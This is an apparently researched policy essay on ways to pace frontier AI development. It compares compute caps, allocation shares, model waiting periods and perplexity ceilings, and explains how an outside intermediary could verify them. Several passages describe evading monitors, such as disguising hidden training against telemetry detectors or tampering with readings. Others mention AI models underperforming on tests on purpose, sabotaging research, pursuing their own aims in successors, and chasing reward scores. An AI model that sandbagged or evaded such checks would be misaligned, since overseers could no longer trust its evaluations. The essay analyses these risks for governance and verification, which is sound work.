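An absolute cap on compute becomes less restrictive over time as engineers learn to get more from each operation. How much this matters depends on where those improvements come from. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete. In the model, time horizons depend on training compute and on better algorithms, which researchers need compute to find through experiments. Because compute and time horizons have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of time horizons. On this view a flat cap is severe, since efficiency gains also run out when compute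 stops growing. But the paper describes its assumption about algorithms as contestable. The assumption rules out AI systems improving their own software fast enough to keep accelerating on the same chips.

A capacity limit restricts the chips themselves, so an inspector can check it by counting chips, or by confirming that the seals on switched-off machines are unbroken, without learning what anyone computes on them. Few other limits can be checked this way. Eli Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every form of pacing less extreme than shutting off the chips requires verified information about how companies divide their compute. But confirming that Cedar kept to a known number of chips would reveal an upper bound on its whole business, including the service to customers that the three firms left unlimited. Cedar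 could also get around the limit by running its chips for more hours, replacing them with faster ones or renting others.

Sealed chips also pose a problem because their owner can switch them back on. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* concludes that restricting training compute leads to a later surge only if the restriction ends suddenly or someone evades it, and if progress can then catch up to roughly where it would have been. Catching up is much easier with a warehouse of idle chips than if nobody had bought them.

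### Limits on the share of compute

An allocation limit restricts how a firm divides the compute it has, without limiting the firm's size. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, worked out such a limit in August 2026, within about a week after employees of the leading developers published their letter on pacing. Its *How to pace the US frontier* assumes that the American government would enforce the rules, though the group thinks agreements between companies might be enough for some of them.

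Under the proposal, each company would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5% for developing new capabilities. Auditors working inside the companies would check these percentages. The government would tighten or relax them based on how capable the models are, measured for example with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score.

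Under a 5% limit, a firm with 100 units of compute can use 5 for capabilities research. If it buys more chips and its total triples to 300 units, it can use 15, and the intermediary will correctly report both times that it kept to the limit. Rivals learn nothing about the firm's size from these reports, but they also don't learn that its capabilities research has tripled.

Growing this way is expensive because the firm has to acquire 20 units to gain one more for capabilities. Of the other 19, 14 serve customers and 5 go to published safety research. But the 14 earn revenue, so a firm with enough demand could afford to keep expanding. If the agreement is meant to stop growth, it could fix each firm's allowance at 5% of the compute it had on the starting date. The firm in the example would then stay at 5 units, or 1.7% of its enlarged total, and the intermediary would need to know the starting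 total as well as the current one.

A fixed share therefore mostly delays AI progress. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A company that gives up much of its compute therefore loses less ground than one might expect. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project's newer, simpler plan, in which companies regularly disclose how they divide their compute, an auditor verifies the disclosures, and a cap then limits the share for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar answer. In their sample disclosure, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities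 research. Cutting that to 15% is a little more than a fourfold reduction, which growth at the recent six-month doubling time would reverse in about a year. After that, research compute would keep growing as fast as before.

The August proposal has the same weakness, but at a worse time. The AI Futures Project found that a constant share gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. The group would rather have that time later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could help more with safety research.

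Rivals would also learn more from Larsen and Dean's public disclosures than from a verdict. If Birch saw that the share of compute Cedar used to serve customers had fallen between quarters, it might guess that Cedar was running a large training run. An intermediary could check the same breakdown and announce only that capabilities research stayed below 15%.

The intermediary still has to check whether work labelled as customer service really is customer service. A company could have a friendly outside firm use its models to produce training data, or to attempt tasks for reinforcement learning (training that strengthens whatever earned a high score), and then send back the results. The company could also train on its customers' conversations. To prevent this, the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on customer data. Auditors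 would then have to check these two promises as well.

Even small amounts of undeclared compute undermine a limit this tight. If a firm has 100 units of compute and uses five for capabilities research, five hidden units would add only 5% to its total compute but would double that research. An allocation limit also carries the same legal risk as a cap on research, because both slow innovation.

### Publishing research instead of judging it

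The 25% floor brings back the problem of deciding what counts as safety research. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and a company knows much more about its own research than any regulator does.

It would have auditors check that the company published the work, rather than decide whether the work was about safety. A company that used this compute for capabilities research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor, so it would have little reason to cheat, and outsiders could see for themselves if it did. A company could also meet the requirement by donating the compute to safety nonprofits.

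The AI Futures Project would start with a floor of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Companies would publish all results and code from this compute by default, with exceptions approved in advance for code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more. The auditors would see complete records of the work and make sure that any progress on capabilities was made public. Once the arrangement seemed to be producing mostly safety research, the floor would rise to 25%.

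Strict publication rules can make the research less useful. A company that must publish everything will keep its best code and newest methods out of its safety experiments, even though these most need studying. The group also considers letting auditors confirm that unpublished work is about safety and estimate how much it would improve the company's models, but auditors would then have to make the kind of judgement that publication was meant to avoid.

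Safety research can still help capabilities when it is published. When the AI Futures Project modelled the 70% and 25% floors, it assumed that spillovers from safety work would be equivalent to spending another 5% of a firm's total compute on capabilities. On that assumption, the firm with 100 units would have the equivalent of 10 units of capabilities research rather than 5, and 30 rather than 15 after it tripled in size.

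Published research can also help rivals estimate a company's total compute, which a limit stated as a share would otherwise hide. Suppose a rival estimates from Cedar's papers and code that the published experiments took 50 million chip-hours. If the intermediary has confirmed that these experiments used at least 25% of Cedar's compute, the rival can conclude that Cedar used no more than 200 million chip-hours in total. To prevent this, Cedar would have to leave the size of its experiments out of its publications, and even then an expert could often make a reasonable guess.

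### Putting all compute on inference

Raising the allocation limit's floor for external inference to 100% would stop all training. Companies could keep serving customers with their existing models but would have to leave the rest of their chips idle. The AI Futures Project suggests this as a stopgap that the government could impose with almost no preparation and keep in place until it had the means to let training resume.

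An intermediary could check a limit of zero more easily than a 5% share, because it would only have to establish that there was no research, not measure how much there was. A finding of compliance would also reveal very little, since everyone already knows that a complying firm's research compute is zero, and a firm with 100 units of compute would get the same finding as one with 1,000.

Progress would not stop entirely. Companies that saw the halt coming could generate large amounts of training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making inference cheaper. The stored data, cheaper inference and any chips bought during the halt would help them move quickly afterwards, so a sudden end to the halt could cause the kind of surge that AI Impacts describes. Much safety research also involves training models, so an exemption for it would be desirable, but the intermediary would then have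 to distinguish safety work from capabilities work after all.

### Older models and waiting periods

As an alternative to the shares, the AI Futures Project proposes slowing research by letting companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could still train and sell a better model, but it would have to wait nine months before using that model to help build the next one.

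The group expects this rule to allow faster progress than the compute floors would while models are weak and slower progress once they are strong, which is closer to what the group wants. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage AI research or shape the next model to share its own aims. Customers would probably get new models before the company's own researchers did, which would give society more time to react. If AI turns out to speed up research only a little, the rule would slow progress only slightly, so people who doubt that a runaway acceleration is coming could accept it too.

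The intermediary would have to record when each model finished training and then examine the work the company's models do. Someone would have to decide whether a model that repairs a data-processing program is assisting with AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make that distinction. It would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, unless the exemptions made the rule too easy to evade. The intermediary's finding would disclose nothing about the company's compute. But the intermediary would still have to check compute because, as Lifland points out, a company could use a forbidden model on machines that nobody monitors.

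Amodei proposed a shorter version in his second essay on pacing, in November 2026. The law would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve future ones, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on the essay, adds that models Anthropic considers safe to use internally may still do security and safety research during the wait.

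Forecasters expect these waits to have modest effects:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland (2026) reported these median results in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, where more advanced AI means systems that can do nearly all white-collar work. He generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement in a model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Both sets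 of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Still, all of them fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped pacing might give.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It moved the start for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. The company said it wanted to protect its models' weights better and improve the models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. According to Mynavi News, it moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, was moving more than 100 others, and would wait longer if the improvements were not ready by January. Smaller-scale research continued, which helps explain why Lifland estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only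 two or three days. He thought the model behind this estimate slightly understated the effect.

Outsiders had no good way to confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the actual one, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. The best evidence for the delay is probably the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October before its stock market listing, which mentioned a delay of "more than a month", because lying to investors in a prospectus carries legal risk. In September, after earlier temporary slowdowns at Anthropic, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler had told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing rather than ad hoc decisions.

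An intermediary could have verified the delay if it had received Anthropic's training schedule in advance. But confirming that a company did not start a major run before a certain date gives rivals a clue to when its next product will appear. A fixed delay before training is one of the easiest limits to state, but confirming it reveals more to rivals than confirming most of the others considered so far.

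### Ceilings on capability

Limits on compute, shares and dates all control what AI can do only indirectly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more direct limit in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Under his proposal, developers would agree on a level of perplexity that none will pass until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour better, for example by finding a successor to today's practice of reading models' written reasoning. Further levels would follow.

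Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the log-perplexity, or loss, over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and the perplexity is e^L, using natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.69, means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower is better, so a ceiling on capability is a floor under the loss.

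On OpenAI's own test data, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. Perplexity is attractive because a limit on it can apply before anyone has worked out what to test for. Such a limit also accounts for better algorithms, unlike a cap on compute.

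Four weaknesses appear in Pachocki's own proposal. Companies use different data, perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, and the measure ignores improvements made after pretraining. The last became the main point of dispute. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the figures and published Anthropic's own, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. He compared it with Anthropic's version of the ECI, as IT之家 reported:

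| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores rather than do what people want. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

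In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit, using 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. At a given perplexity, their ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If the leading companies' private models behave the same way, which is uncertain, a perplexity limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Such a limit would be much weaker than a stop, but it may still be worth having.

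To enforce the limit, an intermediary would run each company's pretrained model on the same secret text and announce only whether the loss stayed above the agreed level. The text has to be secret because a company could otherwise train on it. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Ivanov corrected for the differences in tokens and got much the same result whether he used code, web pages or other text, so this problem looks manageable. Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable.

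Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including capability scores after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, resident auditors and a delay before the company uses a model internally. Capability scores reflect the gains from reinforcement learning, but a company could train its model to score badly on purpose. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by briefly training the model on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability emerges, and by searching the company's research for signs that it taught the model to underperform. Both methods require much deeper access than counting chip-hours. A favourable finding also reveals that the company's best model is below a known level, which tells rivals a lot if the company is probably close to that level.

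A limit on risk would require even more judgement. In August the AI Futures Project thought this was probably the ideal system in the long run. Assessors inside each company would estimate the danger from its work, and the government might require the company to keep the chance of existential catastrophe below, say, 1% per month. By November the group was arguing against relying on such judgements now. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable of great harm is safe. Commercial pressure might also lead assessors to approve dangerous work. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. This is a serious drawback for rivals who see only the verdict, because they would be trusting the intermediary's opinion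 as well as its honesty.

### Limits that begin at a threshold

The AI Futures Project wants to start practising moderate pacing immediately, but the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, prefers to prepare for a slowdown that may never be necessary. In a report responding to the employees' letter, IFP proposes that policymakers first specify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to shift staff and compute towards serving customers and building applications, or towards making AI safer and society more resilient.

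The two groups would move compute to similar places, but IFP's version might still allow AI to improve much faster than it does today. IFP thinks there is fairly good evidence that AI is automating its own development, but much weaker evidence about the resulting risks. It therefore favours measures that have few downsides, or bring other benefits, if the danger turns out to be small. It also wants to avoid disadvantaging cautious companies or creating a regulator that someone could misuse.

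A conditional limit requires an intermediary to make two findings instead of one. It must establish whether a company has crossed the threshold and, if so, whether the company then moved its compute. Announcing that a company had crossed the threshold would tell rivals that it had made a breakthrough in automating research, which is among the most sensitive information a company can have. Withholding the name would help only a little with three firms. If the intermediary announced that one of them had crossed the threshold, and it was neither Alder nor Birch, each of those two could rule itself out and would have only two candidates left.

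### The limits compared

The table shows what an intermediary would have to check under each limit, and what Birch would learn if the intermediary announced that Cedar had complied.

| Limit on Cedar | What the intermediary measures | What Birch learns | How the limit fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute cap on operations | Total research compute, and past use if the cap depends on it | An upper bound on Cedar's research, if Birch knows the cap | Better algorithms get more from the same compute |
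| Capacity limit or sealed hardware | Chips owned, rented and sealed | An upper bound on Cedar's whole business, if Birch knows the limit | Faster chips, longer hours, or a surge when the seals come off |
| Allocation limit | Total compute and how Cedar divides it | Cedar's research share is within the limit, but not its size | Research grows as Cedar buys more chips |
| All compute on inference | Whether any compute does something else | Almost nothing beyond the fact of compliance | Stockpiled data and a surge afterwards |
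| Minimum age for models used in AI research | Training dates, and what models do inside Cedar | Cedar's researchers use only older models | Secret use of newer models, or research passed off as exempt work |
| Fixed delay before training or use | Planned and actual dates | A clue to when Cedar's next model will appear | Other research continues during the delay |
| Capability ceiling | Test results for unreleased models | An upper bound on Cedar's best model | Gains the test misses, or deliberate underperformance |

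## Measuring how a firm uses its compute

Most of these limits depend on a count of chips, chip-hours or operations, and no single instrument produces that count. To check Cedar's figure, the intermediary has to piece together a count from records that Cedar, its suppliers and its data centres mostly keep for other reasons, such as billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much compute a customer has used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds a second step, in which the verifier compares that total with the company's declared uses and looks for compute they don't explain.

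### From chip-hours to operations

The basic sum is

operations = chips × seconds × top speed per chip × utilisation

where utilisation is the fraction of top speed that the chips achieve on average. An inspector can pin down the first three fairly well. Utilisation is harder, because it ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the work, the hardware and how well the engineers have set up the job.

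*EngGPT2* (2026), for example, reports that training the language model of that name took about 250,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, and the developers calculated a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP. That is about 6.3 × 10¹³ operations a second for each chip, or roughly 20% of an A100's rated speed. An outsider could check the hours against a bill, but the 20% comes from the developers' own measurements. If it were 30%, the total would be 50% higher.

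The account also includes a detail an auditor would ask about. One phase ran for about 20 hours on up to 512 chips, or as much as 10,240 chip-hours, but the developers list only about 2,000. Perhaps most of the chips were used only briefly. The difference is about 3% of the total, which hardly matters for this model but could matter for Cedar, which reported finishing only 3% below its ceiling.

Chips used for research tend to have low utilisation. The AI research group Epoch AI notes that chips used for experiments spend more time waiting between runs, recovering from failed jobs and sitting idle during bug fixes. In its figures for three companies, final training runs account for only a small share of spending on research compute. An intermediary that measured only those runs would therefore miss most of the research.

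Since Alder, Birch and Cedar set their ceilings in chip-hours, the intermediary does not need to know their utilisation. However, an hour on a new chip counts the same as an hour on a much slower old one. The contracts could fix this by converting all hours into a standard unit. Analysts often use the H100-equivalent, meaning the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for frontier AI.

### Which records exist, and who else can confirm them

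| Record | What it shows | How precise it is | What it exposes about Cedar | Who else can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and inventories | How many chips Cedar could run | Exact after a physical count, rough when outsiders estimate it | The size of the whole business | Manufacturers, distributors, data-centre landlords |
| Cloud bills | Chips rented, and for how long | To the hour or better, though rented chips may sit idle | Rented capacity and when it grew | The cloud provider |
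| Job logs | Which jobs ran, when, and on how many chips | Very precise if honest | Projects, schedules and priorities | Usually nobody |
| Electricity use | When machines were busy | Good for busy hours, poor for operations | The timing of large runs | The utility, or an inspector with a meter |
| Network traffic | How much data machines exchanged | Good for spotting large-scale training | Hints about the size of the models | The data-centre operator, or an inspector with a monitoring device |
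| Chip telemetry | How hard each chip worked, second by second | High, if nobody has altered the readings | The type of work, but not its content | The cloud provider, if Cedar rents the chips |

How many chips a company has is already less secret than how it uses them. Epoch AI estimates from outside that OpenAI's capacity grew from 386,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 1.7 million in 2025, with a wide margin of error. It also tracks chip supply. According to its *Data Insights*, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the chips Google designs for AI, reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Letting an intermediary count Cedar's chips would therefore reveal less of its confidential information than letting the intermediary read the job logs.

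Cloud bills are the best evidence of how much a firm uses rented chips, because the provider keeps them and has its own reasons to get them right. Heim and colleagues judge them highly difficult or impossible for a customer to alter. They also learned from interviews with six providers that many already collect technical data, such as power use and traffic between machines, to help run their services. The providers generally cannot see a customer's code or data. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that a government in the United States could probably demand the usage figures more easily than the content, since customers who encrypt their content keep a stronger claim to privacy. An intermediary would not need such powers if Cedar's contract authorised the provider to talk to it.

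This works less well for companies that own their data centres. Google's cloud division can record the compute that Google's AI researchers use, but both belong to Google. Heim and colleagues want the rules to treat compute supplied within a company the same way as rented compute. That would close a loophole, but the records still wouldn't be independent.

Job logs come from a scheduler, the program that assigns waiting jobs to free chips. They are the only records in the table that directly describe what the hours were used for, but Cedar's own staff write the descriptions. The logs are useful mainly because a false entry would also have to be consistent with the bills, the meters and the inventory.

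Electricity meters can show that a server was busy, which is enough to count its chip-hours. They are much worse for counting operations, because the energy each one takes varies with the chip's temperature, its clock speed and the type of calculation. Telemetry, the readings a chip produces about its own activity, is more detailed but easier to falsify. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn that current chips offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a capable owner can modify the chips.

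### Reconciling the jobs with the capacity

Suppose Cedar has 200,000 chips and the second half of the year has 184 days, or 4,416 hours. The intermediary could draw up this account:

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Total capacity (200,000 × 4,416) | 883 |
| Declared research | 290 |
| Declared service to customers | 475 |
| Declared idle time and repairs | 68 |
| Unexplained | 50 |

If all 50 million unexplained hours went to research, Cedar's research total was 340 million hours, above its ceiling of 300 million. But the chips might just as well have been down for repairs that nobody logged. Electricity meters could partly settle this by showing whether the chips were busy.

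The account has to be accurate to be useful. Cedar claims to have stayed 10 million chip-hours below its ceiling, just over 1% of its capacity. A 2% error in the inventory would be nearly 18 million chip-hours, more than the margin it claims.

Cedar's accounts could add up and still be false, because it could label research as service to customers or exaggerate how long a permitted job took. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests countering such exaggeration by counting only the time an efficient company would have needed for each job. For example, Cedar might declare that a training run of 10²⁶ operations took 80 million chip-hours. If each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and a well-run job reaches 50% utilisation, the run needed only about 56 million chip-hours. Cedar would still have to explain the other 24 million.

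This rule is hard on an honest firm with mediocre engineers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that the verifier help such a firm become more efficient, perhaps with compensation, but the firm might hesitate to take engineering advice from a body that also works with its rivals. The intermediary also needs evidence that the run really involved 10²⁶ operations, which it could get by repeating parts of the run.

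Chips often repeat calculations during training because that can be quicker than fetching a stored result. The repeats use electricity and time but do not count as extra work on the model. The contracts should therefore specify whether "operations" includes these repeats. Otherwise, two careful accountants could reach different totals for the same run.

### Telling training from inference

To test the line for customer service, the intermediary needs a way to recognise inference without reading what customers typed. Scale is one clue, since a customer who rents tens of thousands of chips connected by very fast cables is more likely than most to be training a large model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that companies also train with low precision, so number format is a poor clue, even though some people expect training to use more precise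 numbers than inference.

Communication between machines reveals more about how a firm uses its compute. In large-scale training, many copies of a model process different data and then combine the corrections to their weights after every step. In inference, one copy can answer a question without exchanging data with the others. For a model with 671 billion weights, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* that each group of chips has to exchange around 10¹¹ bytes a second in training but only about 10⁶ in inference. Limiting the connections between groups (an interconnect limit) could therefore block most large-scale training while still letting the firm serve customers.

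Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this idea in a project supervised by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They connected two computers, each with two A100 chips, trained two language models across them, and ran inference that produced text, images and video. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the computers. Text inference averaged around 10 kilobytes a second, and even image generation peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second. A limit of 1 megabyte a second separated training from inference.

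They then tried DiLoCo, a training method designed for slow connections, in which each computer works alone for long stretches before combining its results with the others. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The alarm still went off, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second.

The result is promising, but the test involved only four chips. The monitoring software ran on the computers under test, so their owner could easily have falsified the readings, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeded the limit, so the rules would need an exception for that. The limit also does not restrict training that fits inside a single group of chips.

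Cedar could apply an interconnect limit only to the machines that serve customers. The intermediary would then mainly have to meter Cedar's research machines and check that nobody had removed the limit from the others. It would see how much data moved, but the data could stay encrypted.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used the chips' own readings. They recorded nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and how busy the chip was, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. The runs included ordinary training and inference, training disguised as something else, and unrelated work such as video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They used these runs to build a program that tells training from everything else. It classified 98.2% of the samples correctly, missing about 1% of the training and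 wrongly flagging about 3% of the other work.

Those error rates are low enough to decide where to look but too high to establish Cedar's total. Three per cent of its 475 million hours of customer service is more than 14 million hours, which exceeds the margin by which Cedar says it complied. The intermediary could subtract the expected false alarms, but it would first have to measure the error rate for Cedar's own mix of work.

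Rahman and Tajdari also spent five rounds designing disguises and retraining the program to catch them. The program was right 95.2% of the time on average against types of disguise it had not been trained on. Its accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% when the person hiding the training had studied how the program worked, so an intermediary would have good reason to keep its own version secret. Training that ran on several chips at once was much harder to disguise, and the program caught at least 99.6% of it. This result matters more than the single-chip results because frontier models train on thousands of chips, although the largest test used only eight. All these figures assume that the owner cannot tamper with the readings, and preventing that would require more secure hardware.

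### Sensors outside the chip

An intermediary that does not trust Cedar's readings could install its own sensors. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detector trained only on permitted work flagged anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. It detected all 188 scored episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

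One false alarm every 8.8 hours would be tolerable for a single chip, but Cedar's 200,000 chips would produce more than 20,000 an hour. The intermediary would therefore have to look for patterns across many chips. The method also depends on recordings of the permitted work that contain no training. If training contaminates them, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a problem, so the intermediary would have to supervise the recordings closely.

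A meter on a whole building would be much cheaper than a probe on every chip. During large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. In simulated data where the operator did not try to hide training, the detector found at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a main training run. The team had no measurements from a real facility. Some ordinary inference also has a regular rhythm, so an alarm would be a reason to ask Cedar for its job logs rather than proof of a breach.

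A firm may benefit from cheating even if its disguise is imperfect, but disguises can require a lot of extra compute. Kimpson and colleagues found that in small-scale training, the most effective way of hiding from their detector required nearly twice as much compute to reach the same result. A firm that cheats to get more research done would lose much of what it gained.

### Reinforcement learning and research agents

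All these tests look for signs that a company is updating a model's weights. In reinforcement learning, these updates are a small part of the work, because the model first has to attempt a large number of tasks. Most of the chips may spend their time generating these attempts, which is inference and can look much like serving customers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin concede that interconnect limits may not be effective against this kind of training.

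Research agents make the problem worse. The three firms' agreement counts the agents' compute as research, but all of it is inference, so even a perfect detector of training would not count it as research.

The intermediary therefore needs to know who the inference was for. Customer requests come from outside the cluster, and cloud providers already measure the data entering and leaving their clusters. Cedar also bills its customers, often by the token. The intermediary could use the bills to estimate how many chip-hours an efficient company would have needed to produce those tokens, and ask Cedar about any large excess. Free services complicate the estimate, and so would a friendly customer who bought inference on Cedar's behalf.

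Financial accounts provide a rougher check. Epoch AI infers from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, a split of roughly 60 to 40. Companies pay different prices for different chips, so spending is a poor measure of hours of chip use. But a financial auditor examines the accounts for other purposes, and Cedar would have to explain any discrepancy between what it told investors and what it told the intermediary.

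### Undeclared compute

None of these checks covers undeclared compute, such as the 60 million chip-hours that Cedar might be using in a foreign data centre.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed one of the first detailed designs for monitoring training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights held in their memory, and inspectors would examine a sample of chips and compare the copies with the company's training records. Because this would fail if a company could hide some of its chips, governments would also track every new chip through the supply chain. Shavit acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The number has since grown enormously, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide.

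Of these, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China in general, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Cedar's hidden 60 million chip-hours would take fewer than 14,000 chips running for the whole half-year.

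Sales records could narrow the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments collect several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. Three companies cannot compel Nvidia to disclose its records, but Cedar could authorise its suppliers to confirm what they delivered. That would expose a false inventory, but not a purchase through a supplier or shell company that Cedar did not disclose.

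Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, if the owner doesn't try to hide them. A program that searched satellite images for data centres missed all four in its sample that were below that size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

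Cedar's foreign data centre would draw about 14 megawatts, so a satellite would probably find it. But satellite images would not reveal that Cedar was renting compute in someone else's data centre. Renting is a more obvious route than building a secret site, and plenty of compute is available to rent. Epoch AI estimated that, at the end of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

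The data centre's owner can therefore provide more useful evidence than a satellite can. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers investigate who ultimately controls any customer renting enough chips to train a frontier model. A company could still divide its work among several providers so that none noticed anything unusual. Somebody would have to compare the providers' records to detect this, and providers outside the agreement would have no duty to supply theirs.

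Employees may know about computing that a firm's records omit. Large AI projects involve hundreds of people, and staff at chip suppliers and data centres can also notice an undeclared site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends giving these workers a safe way to speak to the verifier in person, because a company can monitor its employees' computers. An engineer who doesn't know that Cedar is breaking an agreement might still mention working on machines that aren't in any inventory.

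## Placing records in the custody of an outside body

Someone has to read the bills, job logs and meter readings that show how Cedar used its compute. The simplest arrangement is to hire people from outside the three firms, let them see the records and bind them to secrecy. It requires no new technology. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outsiders this kind of access, though to study safety rather than verify a compute limit.

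### From appointment to destruction

Alder, Birch and Cedar would start by choosing an intermediary. Each firm needs the power to reject a candidate, because a firm that distrusts the intermediary will not believe its finding that a rival complied. The intermediary needs a fixed term of perhaps three years that no single firm can cut short, so that Cedar, for example, could not dismiss it just before an unfavourable finding.

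Each firm would sign its own contract with the intermediary, the pattern Felstead considers easier to defend. The contracts would be identical except for a confidential annex stating each firm's ceiling. If the intermediary published the common text, each firm could see that its rivals had accepted the same terms, and officials could see what the agreement covered. The contract would also authorise Cedar's cloud providers and chip suppliers to answer the intermediary's questions.

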